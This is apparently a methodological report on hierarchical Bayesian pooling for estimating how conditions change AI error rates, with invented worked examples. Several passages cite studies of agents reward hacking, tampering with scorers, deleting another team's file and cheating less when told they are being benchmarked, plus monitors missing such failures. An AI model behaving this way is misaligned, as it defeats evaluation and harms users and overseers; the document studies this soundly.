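# Hierarchical Bayesian pooling of evidence on how conditions change AI error rates

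## What a condition effect is and why the evidence has to be combined

Hierarchical Bayesian pooling is a statistical method for estimating many related quantities together when there is little data on each one. It treats the quantities as members of one population, uses all the data to estimate how much they differ, and moves each estimate toward the population average. The less data an estimate is based on, the further it moves. Statisticians have used the method to estimate radon levels in houses, deaths after surgery and batting averages. In the study of AI failures, the quantity can be a condition effect, which is the change in an AI component's failure rate when one circumstance changes.

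Suppose a company wants a language model to answer staff questions from retrieved documents that sometimes contradict each other. A risk analyst has to estimate how much the contradictions raise the model's failure rate. Often nobody has tested that model on that task with contradictory documents, or somebody ran a few dozen trials and saw two failures. The analyst does have scattered sets of trials on other models and tasks, but most of those also produced few failures.

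Circumstances like this one matter because failure depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that two people running the same program can face different chances of failure, since one of them may keep meeting the inputs that trigger a fault. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says a reliability assessment should measure, among other things, how performance degrades as operating conditions vary. There is already a literature on contradictory documents. The test tasks in *ConflictScore* (2026) include writing a short report from several documents and choosing between two answers after reading retrieved web pages.

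### Failure rates, odds and multipliers

Zhao defines a failure as the system not providing the required service under the specified conditions. The failure rate is the probability of failure on one demand, where a demand is one complete request. The obvious estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials. For that estimate, Zhao requires that the tests sample demands the way real use does, that the outcomes be independent, and that whoever judges the outcomes do so accurately.

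A failure rate can also be expressed as odds, which are the failures divided by the successes. For example, 12 failures in 200 trials make a failure rate of 6% and odds of 12/188, or 0.064. The odds ratio is the odds with the condition on divided by the odds with the condition off. From here on, this report measures condition effects by the natural logarithm of this ratio, called the log odds ratio. A log odds ratio of 0 means the condition does not change the odds of failure, a positive value means it raises them, and 0.69 means it doubles them.

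Analysts prefer this scale partly because a log odds ratio can take any value and its estimates follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, as Bland and Altman (2000) explain in *The odds ratio*. Also, for rare failures the odds ratio is close to a plain ratio of failure rates. A rise from 2% to 6% has an odds ratio of 3.1 and a ratio of rates of 3.0. When failures are common, the two measures differ more. A rise from 40% to 70% has an odds ratio of 3.5 but a ratio of rates of only 1.75. *The relative merits of risk ratios and odds ratios* (2009) confirms that for common outcomes the odds ratio lies further from 1. Ratios of rates, however, are limited by the starting rate. Cochrane, which publishes a standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, notes that if the rate is already 66%, no condition can multiply it by more than about 1.5.

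A multiplier is the factor by which a condition raises a nominal error probability, or its odds. The word comes from human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people fail at tasks such as running a nuclear plant. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) describes how the field multiplies a nominal error rate by fixed factors for circumstances such as time pressure. *NuHF Claw* (2026) gives the US nuclear method SPAR-H as an example.

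### Four tested models and one untested

The running example is an invented dataset. Four models, A to D, each did the same task 200 times with consistent documents (condition off) and 200 times with contradictory ones (condition on). Each model-task pair, tested both ways, is called a cell. The company wants to deploy a fifth model, E, which nobody has tested.

| Model | Failures, condition off | Failures, condition on | Odds ratio | Log odds ratio | Standard error (log scale) | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
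|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (2%) | 12 (6%) | 3.1 | 1.14 | 0.59 | 0.99 to 9.9 |
| B | 10 (5%) | 18 (9%) | 1.9 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.84 to 4.2 |
| C | 2 (1%) | 14 (7%) | 7.5 | 2.01 | 0.76 | 1.7 to 33 |
| D | 8 (4%) | 10 (5%) | 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.49 to 3.3 |
| E | no trials | no trials | – | – | – | – |

The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically wander if someone repeated the whole experiment. Bland and Altman calculate it by adding up the reciprocals of the four counts in the cell and taking the square root. Model A had 4 failures and 196 successes with the condition off, and 12 failures and 188 successes with it on, so the standard error is √(1/4 + 1/196 + 1/12 + 1/188) = 0.59. The 1/4 alone makes up nearly three quarters of the sum. Precision here depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester saw, because the reciprocals of the success counts are so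 small. The 95% interval in the last column extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the log odds ratio, converted back to an odds ratio.

Those intervals are very wide. Judging from model A's trials alone, contradictory documents might have no effect, or they might raise the odds of failure nearly tenfold. Only model C's interval excludes "no effect", but C's estimate is the least stable of the four. Its odds ratio would be 4.9 if C had failed three condition-off trials instead of two, and 15 if it had failed only one.

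More trials would help. If model A's true error rates are 2% and 6%, it takes roughly 1,700 trials per arm to reduce its standard error to 0.2, which is enough to estimate the odds ratio to within a factor of about 1.5. That may be affordable for short questions with automatic checks, but it usually isn't for long agentic tasks. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, that a single task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At $100 a run, model A's cell alone would cost about $340,000, and those runs would provide no data on model E.

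Real evaluation data can be harder to analyze than the invented table. In *DEPART* (2026), a study of how model accuracy varies across languages, many combinations of language and benchmark had only one trial. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment on AI edits to large files of R code. In 81.9% of its combinations of task and experimental arm, a model got every run right or every run wrong. When an arm has no failures, its odds are zero, and the other arm's odds can't be divided by them. Cochrane describes the standard fix, which is to add half a count to each of the four numbers, but this usually biases the estimate toward no difference.

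### Updating a belief with trial results

Bayesian statistics lets an analyst combine sparse data with other knowledge. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity that describes what they believe before counting the trials. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results under each possible value. The analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives the posterior, which describes what the analyst should believe afterwards.

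With the condition off, model A failed 4 of 200 trials. Exactly 4 failures would occur about 20% of the time if the true failure rate were 2%, and 1.7% of the time if it were 5%. The likelihood of a 2% rate is therefore about eleven times that of a 5% rate.

Suppose the analyst's experience with similar components suggests a rate around 5%, but the analyst is not very sure of it. A beta distribution can express this belief. Beta distributions are a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters. Beta(2, 38) has an average of 2/40, or 5%, and carries about as much weight as 40 earlier trials with 2 failures. (Other conventions exist. The worked guide to pooling for the statistical software Stan subtracts one from each parameter, so the flat curve Beta(1, 1) counts as no trials.) The analyst updates a beta prior by adding the number of failures to the first parameter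 and the number of successes to the second.

Beta(2, 38) + 4 failures and 196 successes → Beta(6, 234)

The posterior average is 6/240, or 2.5%, and 95% of the posterior lies between roughly 0.9% and 4.8%. The estimate has moved most of the way from the prior's 5% to the data's 2%, because the data contain 200 trials and the prior carries the weight of only 40. The estimate also depends on the strength of the prior. A Beta(20, 380) prior has the same 5% average but ten times the weight, and it would give a posterior average of 4%.

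Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply this update to real counts, and their results also show how it can go wrong. They had three models read the official pages for nine chemicals and return each chemical's hazard codes, ten times per chemical. On the seven chemicals with more than one code, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. All seven Gemini failures came from one chemical, so they are closer to one failure seen seven times. When the team counted chemicals instead of runs, the failures became 0, 1 and 3 out of seven, and the estimates of Gemini's overall failure rate under a set of reasonable priors went from 8–13% to 12–42%. Similarly, the 200 trials per arm in the running example count as 200 independent observations only if each uses a different input.

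### Three ways to pool

A prior for model A's condition effect could come from experts or from evidence on models B, C and D. How much weight that evidence deserves depends on how the analyst assumes the four effects are related.

With no pooling, the analyst estimates each cell from its own data and ignores the rest, as in the table above. This assumes that the effects are unrelated, so knowing C's effect would not help the analyst estimate A's. That is a strong assumption for four language models doing the same task. *Hierarchical Bayes*, an online tutorial, says it requires positive information that the groups share no common cause. Luettgau and colleagues warn that statistical models sharing no information between groups overestimate effects and produce conclusions unlikely to hold on future data. No pooling also gives no estimate for model E.

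Complete pooling, at the other extreme, assumes that the condition has the same true effect on every model. The analyst averages the four log odds ratios, weighting each by one over its squared standard error, so B counts most and C least. The result is 0.78, a common odds ratio of about 2.2 with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 3.6. Only the effects are averaged, so each model keeps its own baseline failure rate. Medical researchers combine drug trials in the same way. *Aspirin*, a textbook example with six heart-attack trials, starts by reducing each trial to its observed treatment effect and a standard deviation. Cochrane advises against weighting by standard error when events are rare, because the standard errors are then unreliable. Mantel-Haenszel weighting, which copes better with sparse counts, gives an odds ratio of 2.3 here, so the choice makes little difference in this dataset.

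Complete pooling also gives an estimate for model E. If E fails 3% of the time on consistent documents, a common odds ratio of 2.2 implies that it fails about 6% of the time on contradictory ones, with a range from 4% to 10%. That range is too narrow unless the effect is the same for every model, and we can't tell from these data whether it is. If all four models shared one true effect, their estimates would still differ at least this much by chance about one time in five.

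Partial pooling falls between the other two methods. It assumes that the effects differ but come from a common population, and it uses the data to estimate the population's average (the mean effect) and the typical distance from that average (the between-cell spread). Each cell's estimate is then a compromise between its own result and the average, and the average counts for more when the cell's standard error is large or the spread between cells is small. Model C's estimate of 7.5 would drop a long way toward 2.2, while Model B's would barely change because Model B has the most failures and its estimate is already close to 2.2. The other two methods are special cases of partial pooling. Stan's guide describes complete pooling as a population with zero variance and no pooling as one with infinite variance.

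The guide tests the three methods on baseball, using the first 45 times at bat of 18 players in the 1970 season to predict their results for the rest of it. Roberto Clemente hit safely in 40% of his first 45. Complete pooling predicted 27% for him, as it did for every player, and partial pooling predicted 32%. He hit 35% over the rest of the season. The guide also scores each method by the logarithm of the probability it gave to all 18 players' later results, where higher is better. No pooling scored −97.2, complete pooling −74.7, and two versions of partial pooling −74.3 and −71.6. No pooling therefore did much worse than the other methods here, while partial pooling did only slightly better than complete pooling. The small difference between those two fits the data, since 45 attempts per player were too few to show clearly that the players differed at all.

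Partial pooling can also handle a group with no data, such as model E. The University of Toronto lecture notes *Hierarchical (Multilevel) Models* demonstrate this with 919 radon measurements from 85 Minnesota counties. To predict a reading in a county with no measurements, the method draws that county's values from the estimated population of counties, which gives a wider interval than for a county with data. For model E, partial pooling would likewise give an estimate near the average of the other four models, with an interval that allows for how much models differ from that average.

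All of this holds only if the analyst knows nothing in advance that distinguishes model E from the other models. Statisticians call effects exchangeable when nothing known about them indicates which should be larger. *Hierarchical Bayes* treats exchangeability as the natural default, but it is sometimes false. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a study of seven language models, instructing a model to reason made its answers worse, on average, on questions where nobody can know the odds. That average penalty came from the capable models. The two weakest showed no such penalty, and one of them moved in the opposite direction. An analyst who applied the average to a weak model E would have predicted harm from a condition that, on this evidence, does not harm weak models.

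## Deciding which results may be pooled and how to lay them out

Whether model E's effect can share a prior with those of models A to D depends on what the analyst knows about the five models and how the testers ran them. Summary percentages leave most of that out, so the analyst should start from the individual results and put them in one table.

The table has a row for every combination of model, task, item, condition setting and run, and each row gives the number of failures and trials. An item is one specific input, such as one staff question with its retrieved documents. A run is one attempt at that item. If the testers in the running example had tried some questions more than once, part of the table might look like this:

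| Model | Scaffold | Task | Item | Contradictory documents | Run | Failures | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | basic search | staff questions | 17 | off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | basic search | staff questions | 17 | on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | basic search | staff questions | 17 | on | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A | basic search | staff questions | 18 | off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | basic search | staff questions | 17 | on | 1 | 0 | 1 |

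The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. It needs a column because it can change the results a lot. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across scaffolds, with values from 0.15 to 0.85 depending on the benchmark, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two rows for the same model under different scaffolds are therefore not repeats of one experiment.

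An analyst can add up the runs of one item under one setting, for example as 3 failures in 10 trials, without losing information, as long as the runs differ only by chance. Adding up across items does lose information. If both arms used the same questions, a hard question was hard in both, and the analyst can compare each question with itself only if the counts are kept separate by item. The standard errors in the running example treat the two arms as separate groups of trials, so they are usually too large for paired questions.

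### Giving a condition the same meaning in every row

The condition column is easy to fill in when the experimenter changed only one thing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Some of the experiments changed only the label on a teammate's reward hack, a submission that cheated on the task to pass an automated check. Nearly every agent copied a hack labeled "accepted", and most copied one labeled "rejected". Since nothing else differed, the gap between the two groups is the effect of the label.

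Other conditions come in degrees. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted detectable cheats in a set of coding tasks and varied how much the prompt revealed about them. Recording the level and comparing each level with the least informative prompt is better than using a yes-or-no column, which would lose the differences between levels.

Pooled results can mislead when testers use one name for different changes. Suppose that every tenfold increase in input length adds 0.5 to the log odds of failure on every task. One team compares inputs of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and finds an effect of 0.5. Another compares 1,000 with 100,000 and finds 1.0. If the analyst codes both simply as "long input", the effect seems to differ between tasks when it doesn't. The pooled average of 0.75 also implies that going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies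 the odds of failure by 2.1, when the correct figure is 1.65. The analyst can avoid both errors by recording the length itself and using its logarithm as a predictor.

"Ambiguous instruction" is harder to define, because there is no length to record. In one task the user may have left out a date format, and in another, two colleagues may share the name of the person who should get an email. The model may handle the missing format well but often write to the wrong colleague, so an average of the two effects would describe neither. A written definition helps, for example "the instruction has two readings that require different outputs, and nothing in the input settles which is right". Two people can then code a sample of rows independently and see how often they disagree. If the definition still covers very different cases, they should become separate conditions. Human reliability analysts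 have the same difficulty when simulator data put quite different situations into one category of a performance shaping factor (a rated circumstance such as poor procedures).

The failure column needs the same care, because evaluators define cheating differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes cheating there as including tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was using. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a run as cheating when the model leaves the scope it was given or does something the rules explicitly forbid.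 Whether the deletion would count under that definition depends on the wording of the rules.

UK AISI also relies on an automated monitor that may miss some cases, so it treats its figures as lower bounds. Missed failures have little effect on an odds ratio if the monitor misses the same share in both arms. Suppose model A's failure rates of 2% and 6% are the true ones. If the monitor misses 30% of failures in each arm, the odds ratio stays at 3.1. If it misses 10% with the condition off and 50% with it on, the odds ratio falls to 1.7. An analyst should check the monitor's miss rate separately in each arm, especially when the condition could plausibly make failures harder to spot.

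### Testing whether effects are exchangeable

Once the columns are in order, the analyst can ask which effects are exchangeable and may share a prior. A practical test is to hide the results and ask whether anyone who knows the field would expect a particular effect to be larger than another. If nobody would, the effects can be pooled.

This test concerns what the analyst knows and does not require the effects to be similar. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares a language model with a version given extra training, on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. By its figures, the extra training multiplied the odds of success by between 1.4 and 1.5 in booking, auto insurance and consulting, by 1.2 in retail and by 1.8 in banking support. Few people would have guessed that order beforehand, so an analyst could reasonably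 have pooled the five effects and estimated from the data how much they varied.

Sometimes there is a reason to expect domains to differ. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats coding and law as independent domains because coding relies on formal reasoning and syntax, while law relies on understanding narratives and interpreting norms. It treats subdomains within each domain as related. Full independence seems too strong an assumption, since better models are usually better at both. But the domains do draw on different skills, so the effect of a condition may also differ between them. For example, contradictory documents may be routine in legal work and rare in coding, and a model may have learned to handle them in only one of the two.

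When exchangeability fails, the usual remedy is to add the known difference to the model as a predictor, such as model family, size or task type. With size as the predictor, the model becomes:

effect in a cell = average for large models + (extra effect if the model is small) + the cell's own deviation

Now only the deviations have to be exchangeable. Suppose that models A and C in the running example are small and B and D are large. Complete pooling within each pair gives an odds ratio of 4.3 for the small models (95% interval 1.7 to 10.7) and 1.6 for the large ones (0.9 to 2.9). If model E fails 3% of the time on consistent documents, it would fail about 12% of the time on contradictory ones if it is small and 5% if it is large, compared with 6% under the single pool.

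That is a big difference for the company, but four models are too few to establish it. The small models' odds ratio is 2.7 times the large models', with an interval from 0.9 to 8.1. The grouping is also suspicious, because there are three ways to divide four models into two pairs and this one produces the largest gap. Someone who has already seen the results can nearly always find a feature that separates high effects from low ones. The analyst should choose predictors before seeing the effects, keep them few, and use only features that are also known for the deployed model.

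The other remedy is to split the pool and analyze the parts separately. This makes sense when the condition works through different mechanisms in each part, so that even the spread of effects in one part is a poor guide to the spread in the other. With so few cells, though, the spread in each half of the running example would have to be estimated from only two models. A predictor lets both groups share one estimate of the spread.

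### Different baselines do not imply different effects

Large differences in how often AI models fail don't by themselves rule out pooling them. Gray Swan's cheating test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal, in 62.8%, so their odds of cheating differ by a factor of about 210.

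These figures are baselines. They compare models under one set of circumstances, while a condition effect compares one model with itself under two. If some condition doubled every model's odds of cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra would go from 0.8% to 1.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 62.8% to 77.1%. The rates would rise by 0.8 and 14 percentage points, but the effect on the log odds scale would be the same. The tracker's figures fit this case as well as one where the condition affects only one of the models. Pooling combines only the effects, so such a wide range of baselines does not rule it out.

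Evidence that effects differ has to come from trials with and without the condition. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran such a test on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The task included a planted opportunity to cheat, and the condition was an extra prompt line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, dividing the odds by nearly 7, and from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1, dividing them by less than 1.2. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice chose the prompt line that had looked most telling in earlier work. Even so, the gap is large for two versions of the same model, so analysts should be wary of assuming that models in the same family respond alike.

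A model's baseline can still be a useful predictor, since a model that rarely fails may also be harder to disturb. Plotting observed effects against observed baselines is a misleading way to check this, because the condition-off failure count is also in the denominator of the odds ratio. A model that by chance fails less than usual with the condition off therefore gets both a low baseline and a large effect. This accounts for part of the pattern in the running example, where model C has the fewest condition-off failures and the largest effect, while B and D have the most failures and the smallest effects. A sound analysis estimates each model's true baseline along with its effect and relates those two.

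### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Testers often run each item many times because language models can give different answers to the same input. Repeats show how reliably a model handles that item but almost nothing about untested items. In an extreme case, all seven of Gemini's failures on Tunctürk and colleagues' hazard codes came from one chemical.

Milletarì and Kundu work out the general rule. If testers pick M tasks at random and run each N times, the variance of the average success rate is

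variance = V/M + Q/(M × N)

where V is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and Q is the average variance of a single run. More runs shrink only the Q term. More tasks shrink both.

Their worked example uses 20 simulated tasks with success rates anywhere between 0 and 1, each run 20 times, and the average success rate is 0.48. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, while keeping the task structure gives 0.073, nearly three times as large. The 400 runs therefore provide only as much information about tasks in general as about 46 independent runs would. Under the same assumptions, even unlimited runs of 20 tasks would leave a standard error of about 0.065.

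The analysis can ignore the task structure if the company cares only about those 20 tasks, because more runs can then make the estimate as precise as the company wants. If the company cares about the questions staff will ask next year, it needs more questions, and they have to resemble the real ones. Milletarì and Kundu point out that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

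For condition effects, the variation that matters is how much the effect differs from item to item. Using the same items in both arms cancels much of the difference in difficulty between items, but not this variation. If contradictory documents raise the model's error rate on some questions but not others, an average effect estimated from 20 questions will be imprecise however many times the testers repeat them.

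Agents that can see each other's work can influence each other's results. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. One early cheat can set off many others, so an analyst who entered each agent as a separate trial would badly overstate the evidence. The table needs a column for the network, which for many purposes is the real unit of observation.

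### Runs that vary more than they should

The binomial distribution describes the number of failures in repeated independent trials that all have the same failure probability. Real evaluation results often vary more than this distribution predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. One cause is a statistical model that gets the probabilities slightly wrong. For example, the Rasch model from educational testing sets the log odds of success equal to the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. An AI model may have a weakness specific to one item that these two numbers can't capture, and the predicted probability is then off in the same direction for all of its runs on that item.

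Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, allow for this by replacing the binomial with a beta-binomial distribution. Each batch of runs has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution around the predicted value, and a concentration parameter κ controls how tightly the draws cluster. For a batch of n runs, the variance of the failure count is the binomial variance multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1). With ten runs and κ = 4, this multiplier is 2.8, so the ten runs are worth about three and a half independent ones. The beta-binomial fitted markedly better on the math problems of AIME 2025 and the agent tasks of Toolathlon. The ranking of the agents barely changed, but the standard approaches substantially understated the uncertainty.

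*HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of how well automated tools rediscover known software vulnerabilities, reports the same pattern. Its beta-binomial Rasch model scored 155 points higher (standard error 21) than the binomial version on a measure of how well each predicts held-out results. Letting vulnerabilities differ in how sharply they separate strong tools from weak ones gave no improvement.

The same mistake can enter through the grading. Some testers ask a language model to judge each answer several times, but those verdicts tend to agree even when they are wrong, so ten verdicts on one answer are still one trial. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a binomial model of such repeated verdicts gave intervals for the judge's rate of wrongly accepting answers. Those intervals contained the rate calculated from human labels in none of 42 settings,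 while the beta-binomial intervals contained it in 31.

### Prompts that are near-copies

Items can also be so similar that they hardly count as separate. Testers often write a prompt that exposes a weakness and then produce many small variations of it. To look for this, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, converted prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. All fifteen benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined showed some clustering.

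Their correction groups similar prompts, assumes that prompts in a group share one success rate, and averages over the groups. It tries many numbers of groups and weights each by how well it explains the results. They tested it on four sets of adversarial prompts with two small language models. It reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73%, and they found that standard methods overcount the independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one set of attacks, the simple average put the models' success rates at 31% and 21%, but the corrected rates were 26% and 24%, so the apparent gap between the models nearly disappeared.

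If the 200 staff questions in the running example overlapped to that degree, they would carry as much information as 36 to 154 independent questions, and model A's standard error would rise from 0.59 to between 0.67 and 1.4.

This method gives every group of prompts equal weight, so a group of 50 near-copies counts as much as a single unusual prompt. That is sensible when the copies exist only because a tester liked the idea. It would be wrong if staff really do ask the same question in 50 ways, because the failure rate is meant to reflect what staff ask, and the copies would then show how common that question is.

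### Checking that the table hangs together

Testers rarely run every model on every task, and the gaps usually have a pattern. The Stanford AIMS Lab's example is LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, whose table of 72 models by 1,055 problems is 88.8% full. The older models are missing results on the newer problems. If those problems are harder, the older models' raw averages overstate their ability. But all the models tried the early problems, so an analyst can use these shared problems to put the models on the same scale.

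Differences between tasks can't be separated from differences between models when the groups of models share no problems. Suppose testers ran models A and B only on staff questions, and models F and G only on contract review. Contradictory documents have an average effect of 1.0 in the first pair and 0.2 in the second. Either contract review is less sensitive to contradictions or F and G are more robust, and the data can't show which.

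A hierarchical model will still split the 0.8 gap between tasks and models, which is dangerous because the trials have no influence on the split. If the prior standard deviation of effects is the same for tasks and models, the tasks get two thirds of the gap. The models' share is smaller because each side averages over two of them. If the prior standard deviation is twice as large for models as for tasks, the tasks get only a third. Hardy and colleagues write in their study of agent leaderboards that hierarchical priors "cannot supply empirical identification between disconnected components".

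An analyst can check whether the table is connected by drawing a dot for every model and every task, and a line between a model and a task wherever somebody tested that model on that task. The table is connected if the lines give a path from any dot to any other. The leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues analyzed covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and it is connected because nine of the models appear on every benchmark.

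Even in a connected table, the direct comparison between two scaffolds can depend on a single model. That leaderboard's USACO benchmark of competitive programming problems covers 13 models and two scaffolds, but only 14 combinations of model and scaffold. Only one model therefore ran under both, and its results are the benchmark's only direct evidence about the difference between the scaffolds.

The most damaging gap for estimating condition effects occurs when some models ran only with the condition on and others only with it off, because the effect is then mixed up with the difference between the models. A small number of extra runs can often fix this. Running model A on contract review, with both consistent and contradictory documents, would connect the two halves of the invented table, and a few dozen well-chosen items would add more information than hundreds of further runs on staff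 questions.

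## Fitting a model that shares evidence across models and tasks

Once the table is connected and the analyst has decided which effects may share a prior, a three-line statistical model pools the evidence. For cell j, let x be 1 when the condition is on and 0 when it is off.

failures ~ Binomial(trials, p)

log odds of p = αⱼ + θⱼ × x

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ)

The sign ~ means "has the distribution". The first line treats every trial in an arm as having the same failure probability p. In the second line, αⱼ is the cell's baseline, its log odds of failure with the condition off, and θⱼ is its condition effect. The third line assumes that all the cells' effects come from one bell curve, whose mean is the mean effect μ and whose standard deviation is the between-cell spread τ. Fitting the model means estimating μ, τ and every θⱼ together.

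Günhan, Röver and Friede (2018), in *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events*, use this structure for drug trials with few side effects. The structure models the counts directly, so an arm with no failures doesn't need half counts added. *Empirical prior distributions for Bayesian meta-analyses* (2023) recommends it for the same reason. If model C had failed none of its 200 condition-off trials, the odds ratio computed from its data alone would be infinite, but its estimate in the hierarchical model would be finite because the other cells make an enormous effect implausible.

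A common shortcut replaces the first two lines with yⱼ ~ Normal(θⱼ, sⱼ), where yⱼ is the cell's observed log odds ratio and sⱼ is its standard error. The calculations below use it so that they can be done by hand. The shortcut is less reliable when counts are small, and model C, with two failures in one arm, is close to the limit of where it is reliable.

### Baselines and effects

Baselines need their own distribution because they vary much more than effects do. Among the cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker, the highest baseline odds are 210 times the lowest, a difference of 5.3 on the log scale. Condition effects may differ by about 0.5 on that scale. A single spread for both would be far too large for the effects, so the model would pool almost no evidence about them across cells.

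*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation for clinical trials. Doctors know many features that predict how a patient will fare, but few that predict whether a drug will work better for that patient, so the coefficients for patient outcome and for drug benefit shouldn't share a prior.

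Günhan and colleagues give each baseline its own very wide prior, Normal(0, 10), instead of pooling the baselines, so the analysis compares the two arms only within each trial. This is enough for estimating the effects, but pooling the baselines as well is useful if the analyst also has to predict how often an untested model fails with the condition off.

If baselines are pooled, the analyst should let them be correlated with the effects. The University of Toronto lecture notes do this for radon, with the basement reading as the baseline and the move to the ground floor as the condition. The move lowers log radon by 0.68 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.34 across counties. The correlation between baseline and effect is −0.34, so counties with high basement readings tend to have larger drops. A similar correlation between failure rates and condition effects would help with model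 E, because a few cheap runs with consistent documents would also give a hint about the condition's effect on that model.

The mean effect μ also needs a prior. One option is an expert prior, covered in a later section. Günhan and colleagues suggest Normal(0, 2.82) as a default, which puts the average odds ratio between 1/250 and 250 with 95% probability and carries about as much information as two extra patients. In the running example, it would change the pooled odds ratio only from 2.37 to 2.33, so I leave it out of the calculations below.

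### Partial pooling by hand

Suppose for now that the analyst knows τ is 0.5. Then 95% of cells have odds ratios within a factor of about 2.7 of the average.

The first step is to estimate μ. A cell's observed effect differs from μ because of its own true deviation, with variance τ², and the noise in its trials, with variance s², so its weight is 1/(τ² + s²). The weights are 1.68, 2.40, 1.20 and 2.06 for models A to D. The weighted average of the four log odds ratios is 0.86, an odds ratio of 2.37, compared with 2.2 under complete pooling. The estimate is higher because adding 0.25 to every variance makes the weights more equal. This raises the share of model C, which has the largest effect, from 12% to 16%.

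The second step moves each cell toward that average:

pooled effect = w × own effect + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

For model C, s² is 0.58, so w is 0.25/0.83, or 0.30. The pooled effect is 0.30 × 2.01 + 0.70 × 0.86 = 1.21, an odds ratio of 3.3.

| Model | Own odds ratio | 95% interval | Weight on own data | Pooled odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 0.99 to 9.9 | 0.42 | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
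| B | 1.9 | 0.84 to 4.2 | 0.60 | 2.1 | 1.0 to 4.1 |
| C | 7.5 | 1.7 to 33 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 1.3 to 8.8 |
| D | 1.3 | 0.49 to 3.3 | 0.51 | 1.7 | 0.80 to 3.7 |

Model C's estimate falls by more than half, and the upper end of its interval drops from 33 to 8.8. The upper end of Model D's interval rises a little, because results from the other three models suggest that its low estimate was partly luck.

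The new intervals allow for uncertainty about μ but not about τ, which matters when the analyst has to estimate τ from the same data. *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (van Aert, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which such intervals contained the true effects much too rarely when the spread was small but not negligible.

### Predicting the effect for model E

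Model E has no data, so the weight on its own data is zero and its estimate is the average, an odds ratio of 2.37. This estimate is uncertain because the four models give only a rough estimate of μ, with a standard error of 0.37, and because model E will differ from μ by an unknown amount with standard deviation τ.

variance for E = τ² + (standard error of μ)² = 0.25 + 0.14 = 0.39

The square root is 0.62, which gives a 90% interval for E's odds ratio of 0.85 to 6.6. The 90% interval for μ alone is 1.3 to 4.3. If model E fails 3% of the time on consistent documents, its failure rate on contradictory ones has a 90% interval of 2.6% to 17% and a median of 6.8%.

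Testing more models shrinks only the second term. If the company tested a thousand models on this task, it would know μ almost exactly, but E's interval would still run from about 1.04 to 5.4.

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, show that the interval for μ alone can be misleading. They compared eight trials of human albumin in critically ill patients, whose results showed no sign of differing, with 80 artificial studies whose results varied widely. Both sets had the same average effect and the same standard error, but a doctor with a new patient would draw very different conclusions from them. Higgins and colleagues therefore regard the predicted effect in a new study as potentially the most relevant result of a pooled analysis. It is the relevant result for a company deploying one particular model.

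Testing E directly is much more informative than testing another model. If the company ran 200 trials per arm on E and saw 6 and 14 failures, the uncertainty about E's effect would fall from a factor of 2.8 either way to 1.9.

### Separating models from tasks

All four cells in the running example are the same task, so τ there measures only how models differ on staff questions. An analyst with several tasks can split the spread into parts:

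effect of a cell = μ + model deviation + task deviation + interaction

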